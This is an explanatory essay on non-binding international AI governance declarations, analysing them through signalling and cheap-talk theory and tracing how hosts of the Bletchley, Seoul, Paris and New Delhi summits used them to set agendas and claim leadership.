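# What international AI governance declarations do in geopolitics

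## What is an international AI governance declaration, and who has issued them?

An international AI governance declaration is a text about artificial intelligence (AI) that governments publicly endorse but that does not legally bind them. Governments typically use one to describe the benefits and harms they expect from AI, set out some principles and promise to keep working together. A government endorses a declaration by letting the organisers list it as a supporter. Diplomats and reporters often call this signing, although governments do not physically sign many of these texts. Governments have also titled these texts statements, recommendations, calls to action and action plans, but the title makes no legal difference.

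The G7 group of rich democracies published a short common vision for AI in 2018, but later declarations build on texts from 2019. In May of that year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted a Recommendation on AI. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from it. The number of texts rose quickly from 2023. That November the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India later hosted summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China and the United States have each proposed their own texts to other states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a UN advisory body that found "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" in circulation, from companies as well as governments. Only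 a few states participate consistently in the most important of these efforts.

AI attracts this much diplomacy partly because a handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and most governments have to accept decisions that those companies and their home states make. Armed forces want the technology too, and a model that writes software for a bank can also help someone break into a bank's computer systems. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the United States, China and 26 other countries accepted that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of the risks are "inherently international in nature". Interest had been growing for some years, with two speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioning AI in 2017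 and about 39 in 2023, according to Natorski.

### Treaties, resolutions, strategies and company pledges

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The main example on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Signing the convention is only the first step in joining it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025) records that the EU signed on 5 September 2024 "subject to its conclusion at a later date", and the proposal to conclude the convention followed in 2025. States also bargain more guardedly over treaties than over declarations. According to Natorski, the United States did not want states' positions on the convention made public, and at its request the negotiators excluded observers from the most sensitive stage.

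UN General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states either, but the Assembly adopts them in the name of all its members. In 2024 it adopted one promoted by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and another promoted by China, on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Both passed without a vote, so there is no record of which governments were for or against them, and co-sponsorship is the closest thing to an endorsement. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that all its member states adopted in 2021, when the United States was only an observer. UN members held their first meeting devoted to AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to a speech the EU's representative gave there (EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial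 Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

A national strategy or framework comes from one government and mostly concerns what happens at home. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also lists China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. Although China alone wrote these two texts, they count as declarations because it addressed them to other states. China has not published a full list of the Initiative's participants, but according to Natorski, around 40 states attended its workshops.

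One company pledge came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where sixteen developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks before the Paris summit the following February. Governments seldom make such specific promises to each other in declarations. The deadline made the pledge easy to check. A civil society tracker found that six firms had met their commitments in full, four in part, and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a publication of the UN's telecommunications agency.

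### Why governments choose soft law

Lawyers class declarations as soft law, meaning international norms that states write down and agree on without making them legally binding. Their advantages are largely practical, starting with speed. The EU took about eleven weeks to approve the Paris summit's statement, which is very little time for a text that all 27 member states had to clear. On 19 November 2024, the European Commission told member governments that it intended to endorse the summit's texts, which it described as non-binding instruments. The Council of the EU, where those governments sit, authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National officials went through drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and had the final version on 4 February (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Two days later, every delegation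 had voted in favour (Council of the European Union, *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE*, 2025).

Soft law also needs no ratification. A US president needs the support of two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty in the ordinary way, but can endorse a declaration without a vote.

Leaving is easy as well. A government that changes its mind can in practice stop acting on the text, without giving notice or facing a court. Drafters also choose wording that gives governments flexibility. The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for AI developers under their Hiroshima Process in 2023, and allowed that jurisdictions might apply it in their own ways. The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is fairly short and contains the word "voluntary" ten times.

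### From first draft to published list

A summit declaration starts with the host country. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes a largely improvised sequence in which each host sets the agenda and has wide freedom over whom to invite.

Officials from the host country usually write the first draft of a declaration. The Netherlands did so for the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, and began negotiating the text before the summit. South Korea drafted the text for the second REAIM summit in 2024 after consulting governments region by region. Companies, academics and campaigners can often give their views early on, but Natorski finds, across a wide range of these processes, that governments keep the negotiation and the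 final decision to themselves.

Officials then negotiate the text, often led by sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government. The sherpas circulate drafts, collect comments and send back revisions, nearly all before any minister arrives. A revised draft of the New Delhi text went to EU member states on 10 February 2026, nine days before the declaration's date (Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). It matches the published declaration except for a few spelling and grammar corrections. The organisers did not yet have the list of endorsers. A version from 13 February, the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), still has a gap for the number of countries and the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsers' names. Three days before the Paris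 summit, its statement likewise had "XX countries" in the opening line (Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025)).

Who has to agree to a declaration depends on the forum. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text, and an adopted text has every member's support. A summit host can instead fix a text and let each country decide whether to endorse it. At Bletchley this made no visible difference, because the UK listed every country represented as an endorser. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom did not endorse the statement, and France published it without them.

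The last step is to publish the declaration with the names of its signatories, though the list may keep growing for months. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

### Who has issued declarations so far

Published counts disagree partly because the lists of signatories grow over time, and partly because some people count organisations as countries or leave out the host. The official list for Bletchley has 28 countries, including the United Kingdom, plus the EU, while Natorski gives 28 participants including the EU. For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission.

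New Delhi is the most confusing case because sources give different totals for who joined its declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives 88 countries in its headline, but in the article India's IT minister counts 86 countries and two international organisations. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, lists 89 names. The Tribune's *Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala join New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 91. The foreign ministry's list, which also includes Colombia, has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

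The newest group of texts concerns supply chains. In December 2025 the United States and six partners launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the minerals, chips, energy and factories on which AI depends. The Washington think tank ITIF (2026) counted 25 signatories of its declaration by August 2026. They include the EU, whose signing the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced in June. ITIF also counted 35 countries behind a separate AI Opportunity Statement. In November 2026 ten Pax Silica partners, including the United States and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

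The table leaves out declarations specifically about military AI. A footnote limits the Paris statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and governments have dealt with military AI in separate texts, including the REAIM documents and a US-led political declaration whose endorsers rose from 47 states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. The table also leaves out regional texts that outsiders cannot join, such as the African Union's 2024 strategy and the declarations that Latin American and Caribbean ministers adopted in Santiago and Montevideo.

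| Date | Declaration | Convener | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | OECD | 47 by 2024, including the EU | Yes | No |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Japan, as G20 chair | 19 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| October 2023 | Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | Japan, as G7 chair | G7 and the EU; a later Friends Group has 54 states and the EU | Yes | No |
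| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | No full list published | No | Yes (author) |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | South Korea and United Kingdom | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | France and India | 58 countries in press reports at the time; later counts are higher | No | Yes |
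| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | None listed | No | Yes (author) |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica Declaration | United States | 7 countries at launch; 25 signatories by August 2026 | Yes | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes |
| November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | United States | 10 countries | Yes | No |

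Washington and Beijing have both endorsed three of these eleven texts: the G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi Declaration.

### Export controls

Some of the governments in the table also restrict what their companies may sell abroad. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or technology to another country. The government publishes a list of items, often defined by technical performance, and specifies which destinations or buyers require a licence. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and a company that ships without one risks fines or prosecution. The most important items for AI are the advanced chips that developers use to train and run their models, and the machines that make those chips. The United States has required licences to sell many of these items to China since October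 2022, and China requires licences to export several minerals that chipmakers need. A government can impose an export control without asking any other state, and the rule binds its exporters as soon as it takes effect.

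## How can a text that binds nobody tell other states anything?

Unlike an export control, a declaration compels nobody to do anything, but it can still change what other governments do if they learn something from it about the signatories' plans. Political scientists use the word "signal" for an act or statement that others use to infer a government's plans. Signals between states are hard to trust because governments often gain by misleading one another. A government that means to race ahead in military AI would like its rivals to think it cautious, so they would expect it to promise caution whether or not it meant to be cautious.

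### When cheap talk is worth listening to

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker faces no penalty for making or breaking it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject the common view that such statements are worthless. If the two sides want much the same thing, a lie that misleads the listener also hurts the speaker. In one of their examples, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Susan says she is going to the second restaurant. Roberto can believe her because she would want him to think so only if it were true, and because once he believes her, she does best by going there.

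Choosing a forum can work in the same way. If ten governments want to compare methods of testing frontier models and do not much mind where, a declaration that names the next summit is enough to bring them there, because a government that sent its experts elsewhere would only miss the meeting. Often, though, governments do mind where they meet. Farrell and Rabin also describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a favourite, the announcements do not settle where they will go. Declarations that name rival forums can have the same result, which is a drawback of forum shopping, the practice of taking an issue to the body where one's own position is likeliest to prevail.

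Talk achieves least in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking its promise whatever the other does. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two business partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does, but if only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. A partner who planned to slack would also promise to work hard, so the other learns nothing from the promise. If two states faced the same incentives when deciding whether to slow the development of dangerous AI systems, a joint declaration in favour of slowing down would change nothing.

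Some governments may prefer that everybody slows down AI development, and race only because they fear being left behind. Their position is like that of two hunters who get 9 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other chases the stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. A promise to hunt stag is then worth keeping if the other hunter believes it. The economist Robert Aumann argued that talk would still fail, because even a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits gains if the other chases the stag. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talking would help a good deal.

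Rivals whose interests partly overlap can inform each other through non-binding statements, as long as those statements are vague. If a state is tempted to exaggerate a little, others will discount any precise claim it makes, and it will exaggerate further to compensate. If it can choose only among a few broad statements, even the smallest exaggeration may be too large to serve its interests. The more the rivals' interests differ, the vaguer a statement has to be to remain credible. This is one reason to expect general language in a text that both Washington and Beijing endorse, in addition to the difficulty of getting dozens of governments to agree on precise wording.

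Diplomats also meet repeatedly, so a government caught lying may not be believed next time. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016), a review of research on diplomacy, describes a model by Anne Sartori in which this risk is enough to make statements informative even when making them carries no direct penalty. States in the model still bluff, but only when an issue is worth risking their reputation over and too minor to fight about. Trager also reports that about half the inferences in documents by British foreign policy elites between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. These elites clearly treated talk as informative, though the figure does not show how often their inferences were right.

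Hostile words can be more informative than friendly ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that a state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, change allies or strike first. A government that threatens another runs those risks, so it has a reason not to make threats unless it is serious. Endorsing a warm declaration about shared benefits carries little such risk.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

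If interests conflict too much for cheap talk to work, a government can try a costly signal, meaning an act or pledge that an insincere government would be unwilling to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader can tie hands by making a public commitment, which creates audience costs, the political or reputational damage from going back on it. A leader can also sink costs by spending money that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops.

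*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. This gives four combinations, of which international relations scholars had named only two, sunk costs and tied hands. Quek called the others instalment costs, which the sender incurs in the future whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it incurs at once but can partly recover by following through. Quek's example of an instalment cost is the yearly expense of running a nuclear base abroad. The cost of building bomb shelters is reducible, because shelters make a war less damaging to a state that goes on to fight it.

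*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a technology policy think tank at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI. The examples in the table come from it.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does keeping its word change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | Promising publicly to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities for testing AI systems |
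| Instalment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres, year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it can recover some of the money | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Research on interpretable models is expensive, but it makes inspections easier and cheaper for a government that carries out the ones it promised. A government that never meant to inspect anything has wasted its money.

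CSET argued that governments need such signals because AI changes quickly, private firms lead much of the work and rivals can easily misread each other. It looked at three cases: military AI and autonomous weapons, American promotion of "democratic AI" (systems built around human rights and privacy), and companies' decisions about releasing language models. The second is the most relevant to declarations. By talking about democratic values, Washington showed a commitment to them, but it also risked alienating partners who do not share them and being accused of hypocrisy. Sending a signal can therefore expose a government to risks it had not planned to take.

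In the company case, Anthropic held back its model Claude until a competitor released something similar, and the report classed the forgone business as an instalment cost. Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026 when, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, it published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access to the model because it was so good at hacking. Rivals may read such a decision as caution or as a display of strength. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* therefore advises governments to consider how and through which channel they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it.

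In December 2017, Quek ran four experiments on 1,707 American adults to test how the size of a cost affects whether people believe a threat. Participants read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then judged how likely X was to carry it out. A high cost made the threat more believable with all four kinds of signal. A low cost helped only if it was reducible. The participants were members of the public judging an imaginary threat, so the results may not carry over to officials judging a promise about AI. If they do, a government that attaches a token cost to its pledge will often be no more convincing than one that attaches none.

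Most declarations require no large payment up front, so any cost has to come from audiences. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, and on average they do better by tying hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands also makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not hold in every real case. Later evidence on audience costs is mixed. Trager reports survey experiments in which voters punish leaders who back down, especially if the threat was specific. Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek cites, examined a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, accept that audience costs exist but find thinner evidence that they are usually big enough to bind a government. In their model, when audience costs are small, a weakly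 committed state can bluff by making the same threat as a determined one and backing down when challenged.

A declaration is therefore cheap talk if nobody would notice or mind a breach, but it ties a government's hands if voters, journalists or other states would punish the government for breaking it.

### What it takes for a pledge to hold

A simple calculation shows how this works. The numbers are only illustrative. A government has promised to test its military AI systems thoroughly, and would gain 8 by skipping the tests and deploying sooner. If others find out, it pays an audience cost of 20. The pledge holds if

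chance of detection × audience cost > gain from breaking the pledge.

With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty for cheating is 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is less than the gain of 8, so the government cheats. At 60%, the expected penalty is 12, so it keeps its word. The break-even point is 40%. If the chance of detection stayed at 25%, the audience cost would have to rise above 32 to deter cheating.

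Declarations tend to do badly on both counts, because it is hard to catch a government breaking a promise to keep working together, and few voters would care if somebody did. The companies' pledge at Seoul had a fixed deadline, which made a breach easier to detect. Whether a government keeps a pledge also depends on what it would gain by breaking it. A government that valued the military advantage at 80 would break the pledge even if it was certain to be caught.

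Even a formal treaty does not always show that a state will keep its word. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) cites a finding that members of military alliances fail to honour their commitments about 25% of the time when war comes. Martin calls most international institutions weak commitment devices because their penalties are big enough to make a fairly reliable state comply but too small to restrain an unreliable one.

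### Why a refusal can reveal more than a signature

Other governments also want to know which signatories mean what they sign. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 governments sincerely support a declaration and 100 do not. Before anybody signs, any one of them has a 50% chance of being sincere. Signing requires nothing of them and looks good, so 95 of the sincere governments sign, and so do 80 of the insincere ones.

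That makes 175 signatories, of which 95 are sincere, so seeing a government sign raises an observer's estimate that it is sincere only from 50% to about 54%. Of the 25 that refuse, 5 are sincere, so a refusal lowers the estimate from 50% to 20%. Refusals are more informative here because they are rare and because insincere governments are four times as likely to refuse.

Even in the example, one refuser in five is sincere, and real refusals are harder to interpret. A government may support a text's aims but dislike its wording or object to the forum. Observers had to weigh such possibilities when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement.

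Martin reaches a similar result with a formal model of states joining an institution. If joining imposes no burden, reliable and unreliable states both join, and existing members cannot tell them apart. A burden separates them if it is greater than what an unreliable state could gain by joining and then cheating, but smaller than what a reliable state gains from cooperation. If it is too great, the reliable states stay away too. In the example, if signing were burdensome enough to deter all but 20 of the insincere governments, a signature would raise other states' belief that the signatory is sincere to about 83%.

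Some evidence for this comes from bilateral investment treaties, which developing countries sign in the hope of attracting foreign capital. Martin describes work by Yoram Haftel which found that investment rose only after both sides had ratified a treaty. This suggests that investors were waiting for a step that took more effort than signing. AI declarations have no ratification stage, so governments that want to stand out from the other signatories must do so another way, such as by paying for testing or passing a law.

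### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon and Quek mostly wrote about threats, but governments generally use AI declarations to reassure each other. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassurance is systematically harder than coercion, for three reasons.

A state whose power is growing has good reason to act peacefully until it is strong enough to do as it likes, so its good behaviour today is poor evidence of how it will behave later. Its threats are more believable, because it will be more willing to fight as it gets stronger. Reassuring others can also harm honest states. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would expose its secrets even if it meant no harm, and if honest governments hesitate to take such steps, dishonest ones can hesitate too without looking suspicious. By contrast, a state that really would fight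 often loses nothing by threatening to. Outsiders also may not know the motive behind a friendly act. A government might endorse a text on AI safety because it fears accidents, wants access to a market or hopes to slow down a competitor.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They do not assume that AI will make such a threat possible, but they worry that adversaries might be tempted to attack first if they believed it would.

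They identify two reasons for rivals to doubt a government's promise, even one made in good faith. The first is power shift. The consequences of breaking the promise may look serious now but be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second is type shift, meaning that a government's intentions can change. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once domination is within reach.

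These obstacles weaken all four kinds of costly signal. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and other states would have little means left to do so. Sunk and instalment costs fail because an aggressive government would accept them too, since it has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as placing assets in escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and governments have hardly any experience with such schemes.

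A more radical option is to build only AI systems that are incapable of helping to overpower another country or that reliably refuse to help. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals. Adversaries would also have to confirm that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, and the tools for checking either are immature.

Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but still think diplomacy is worthwhile. If American officials stress the same goals for years, adversaries get some evidence of American intentions, and regular contact shows whether those intentions are changing. Diplomats also need channels already in place to negotiate and monitor more demanding commitments. Declarations can help build these channels even if nobody trusts their promises.

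Patell and Guest base their case for optimism on uncertainty. Adversaries do not know whether AI can deliver such an advantage, or whether the United States is on course to gain it and would exploit it, so modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack. This is plausible, but uncertainty can also frighten adversaries. Patell and Guest point out that they may assume the worst because nobody has held this kind of power before.

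### One text, several audiences

A declaration has at least five audiences, and each looks for different information in it. When governments agreed at Bletchley that frontier models could do catastrophic harm, a rival could take it as a sign that the other side was at least prepared to discuss the danger. Allies could check whether their partners described the problem in the same way. Undecided states could see which countries had attended and consider whether they might be invited next time. Companies had reason to think regulation was slightly more likely, and voters could see that their government was doing something.

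Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, analyse how a statement's credibility changes when two audiences hear it. Sometimes the presence of each audience keeps the speaker honest with the other. For example, a government may want companies to expect light regulation and voters to expect strict regulation. Neither group should believe what it hears in private, but a public statement may be credible because misleading one group would help the government with that group and hurt it with the other. A second audience can also prevent honest communication. Officials from two rival states might speak frankly about AI accidents in private but be unable to do so in front of their own publics. Farrell and Gibbons use summits as an example, and warn that wholly public negotiations could leave "only vacuous posturing".

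Their analysis also helps to explain why drafters like vague wording. They describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss names the winner, the other candidate leaves, but if the boss reveals nothing, both may stay because they still hope to be promoted. A clause in favour of sharing the benefits of AI can work similarly. Poorer countries may hope it means they will get computing power, while companies may hope it will cost them nothing.

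A government can also use a declaration to take sides. In *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, Foster (2020) studies public acts that require no sacrifice and have no practical consequences, such as symbolic executive orders, and suggests that politicians may use them to show a particular group that they share its preferences. A government could similarly endorse a text that developing countries favour to show that it shares their preferences, even if it never spends anything on it.

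Some governments sign mainly for status. They want a part in the talks, a place on the published list and a reputation as a country whose views count. They get these on the day of the summit, whether or not they believe in the text or act on it afterwards. This makes signatures even harder to interpret. If status led all 100 insincere governments in the earlier example to sign, only 95 of the 195 signatories would be sincere, and the only refusers would be the other 5 sincere governments. A signature would then be very slight evidence against sincerity. However, status can also make a government more likely to keep its pledge, because a government that has built its prestige on a declaration has more to lose if others catch it breaking the text.

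## How do summit hosts use declarations to claim leadership and set the agenda?

The host government usually has the most prestige at stake in a summit declaration. The title often includes the host city, and the host's officials settle much of the content before other governments see a draft. These advantages are especially useful to a middle power, a state with diplomatic and economic weight that is neither the United States nor China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. As a summit host, it could still bring all three together and present them with a draft declaration.

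Political scientists call this agenda-setting: deciding which problems governments discuss, who discusses them and in what words, before anybody takes a decision.

### What a host controls

The AI summits have no fixed membership, so the host's strongest tool is its choice of whom to invite. An uninvited government has little chance to object to the declaration's wording. The host can also admit a country to one session and exclude it from the next. Velasco and colleagues, who consulted organisers of earlier summits, warn that this can look like favouritism and that attendance may change from year to year.

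A summit's name and theme influence which ministers and experts other governments send, and what they can raise without seeming to change the subject. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. A delegation that mainly wanted cheap computing power would have had a harder time raising it at the British summit in 2023 than at the Indian one in 2026.

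The host writes the first draft, so other governments have to argue for each change. Most will probably argue only over the few sentences they care about and accept the rest.

Finally, a host can use the declaration to launch a follow-up body, such as a network, panel or platform. A body with staff and scheduled meetings makes the host's priorities more likely to survive when the next host brings its own.

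### Bletchley Park: a narrow subject and two guest lists

For years, British politicians had discussed hosting a summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed holding a global meeting in London by the end of 2019 on the ethical use of AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the committee thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, organised the November 2023 Bletchley summit around frontier AI, which some scientists feared could threaten humanity's existence, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. The subject suited Britain because Google DeepMind was based in London and no other international forum specialised in the most capable models. But Britain had not regulated the development of frontier models at home, so its claim to leadership rested on expertise and its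 ability to bring people together.

Britain invited 27 countries and the EU. China was the controversial choice, and Sunak defended the invitation shortly before the summit, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. China's presence also helped Britain claim global leadership, because the declaration had support beyond Britain's usual partners. The UK government (2023) announced the declaration as a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations "including the United States and China".

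China did not take part in every meeting, however. Ministers from all the invited countries met on the first day, when Britain published the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU met the heads of ten AI businesses to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among the participants. With two guest lists, Britain could get China to endorse a general text and still discuss testing Western companies' models without Chinese officials present.

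The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI's "enormous global opportunities", as most of these texts do, but nearly all its specific plans concern frontier risk. The signatories set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing policies to deal with them. They also accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances", which left room for governments as different as those of the US, China and Saudi Arabia.

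Britain confirmed the next hosts on the first day of its summit. Before it ended, Sunak also announced an expert panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, whose work became the International AI Safety Report. Velasco and colleagues think that meeting regularly helped turn early discussions into firmer commitments. Getting others to agree to a second summit also makes the host's chosen subject harder to drop.

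### Seoul: why China's name is missing

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in May 2024. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol chaired an online meeting of leaders on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The leaders' session had the theme "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the hosts planned to ask a few participants how they were carrying out their Bletchley commitments. South Korea could therefore widen the agenda without appearing to abandon Britain's.

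The resulting declaration made safety one of three goals. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders agreed that "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity are inter-related goals". Governments also welcomed plans to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models.

Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. They were the same group whose leaders had met without China on the second day of the Bletchley summit, because the hosts reused that guest list. China was not in the session that adopted the text, so its absence from the endorsers is weak evidence that it objected to the contents or had changed its position since Bletchley. Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed a separate ministers' statement the next day, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The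 Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China's failure to endorse that statement is better evidence of reluctance, because it had been invited to the ministers' meeting.

The smaller group could also use different language. Its leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values" and supported the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Neither statement appears in that form in the Bletchley, Paris or New Delhi texts, all of which China endorsed. This is fairly good evidence that the guest list affects the wording, although the hosts might have had another reason to write a different text.

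### Paris: a larger summit and a British refusal

France wanted investment as well as influence. It called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and chose five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance (Down To Earth, *AI Summit 2025*, 2025). Frontier safety became part of just one theme. The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, while Bletchley had about 100 from 30 mostly AI-advanced countries, according to GIGA (2025), a German research institute.

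The Washington think tank CSIS judged in *France's AI Action Summit* that the French approach made consensus much harder to reach but helped attract interest in the country's AI sector. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments. For a host seeking investment, a weaker or more disputed declaration may have been an acceptable trade-off.

China endorsed the Paris statement, as did India, which co-chaired the summit. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The first of the statement's six priorities is "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides". The signatories praised the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits but made few new plans for safety. Most of the follow-up concerned other subjects, including a platform for public interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and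 a network to study its effects on jobs. The statement also lists Shanghai's 2025 World AI Conference among the events where governments would continue the work, so France gave a Chinese forum a place in the follow-up to its summit.

The United States refused to endorse the statement, and so did Britain, which had hosted the first summit in the series. A month earlier, Peter Kyle, the British technology minister, had written of Britain's responsibility to provide global leadership on AI, "as we have done on AI safety".

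The British government gave two main reasons for not signing. According to CSIS, a spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the statement did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that the government also cited the "national interest". According to CEPA, another Washington think tank, both governments that refused to sign also argued that the statement would slow innovation.

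The complaint about governance has some merit. The signatories underlined "the need for a global reflection" and listed the many bodies already discussing AI, but did not explain what each should do. They also did not mention national security.

These reasons are less convincing because Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, even though that text does not contain the word "governance" and refers only vaguely to "potential security aspects". Britain should have refused that text too if it was applying a consistent standard of clarity.

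Britain may have thought a less ambitious statement did less harm. It may also have wanted to avoid endorsing a text that the United States had rejected. The two countries both refused to sign in Paris and both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, which fits the second explanation, but two cases are not enough to establish it. GIGA sees a broader change in which both countries stopped leading the discussion on safety and turned to their own security and domestic laws. That interpretation was reasonable in early 2025, but Britain has since tried to lead again.

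### New Delhi: something for everyone

India wanted to be a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). It also wanted to speak for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. About 118 countries took part in the February 2026 summit (The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026)), and roughly 90 eventually endorsed its declaration, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

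India's influence as host is easy to see in the declaration. India opened the text with a Sanskrit maxim about welfare and happiness for all, and arranged the summit's work under seven "Chakras" and three "Sutras". In the first full section, on "Democratizing AI Resources", governments recognise the importance of making AI more affordable for all countries. The second section covers economic growth, and the third covers security.

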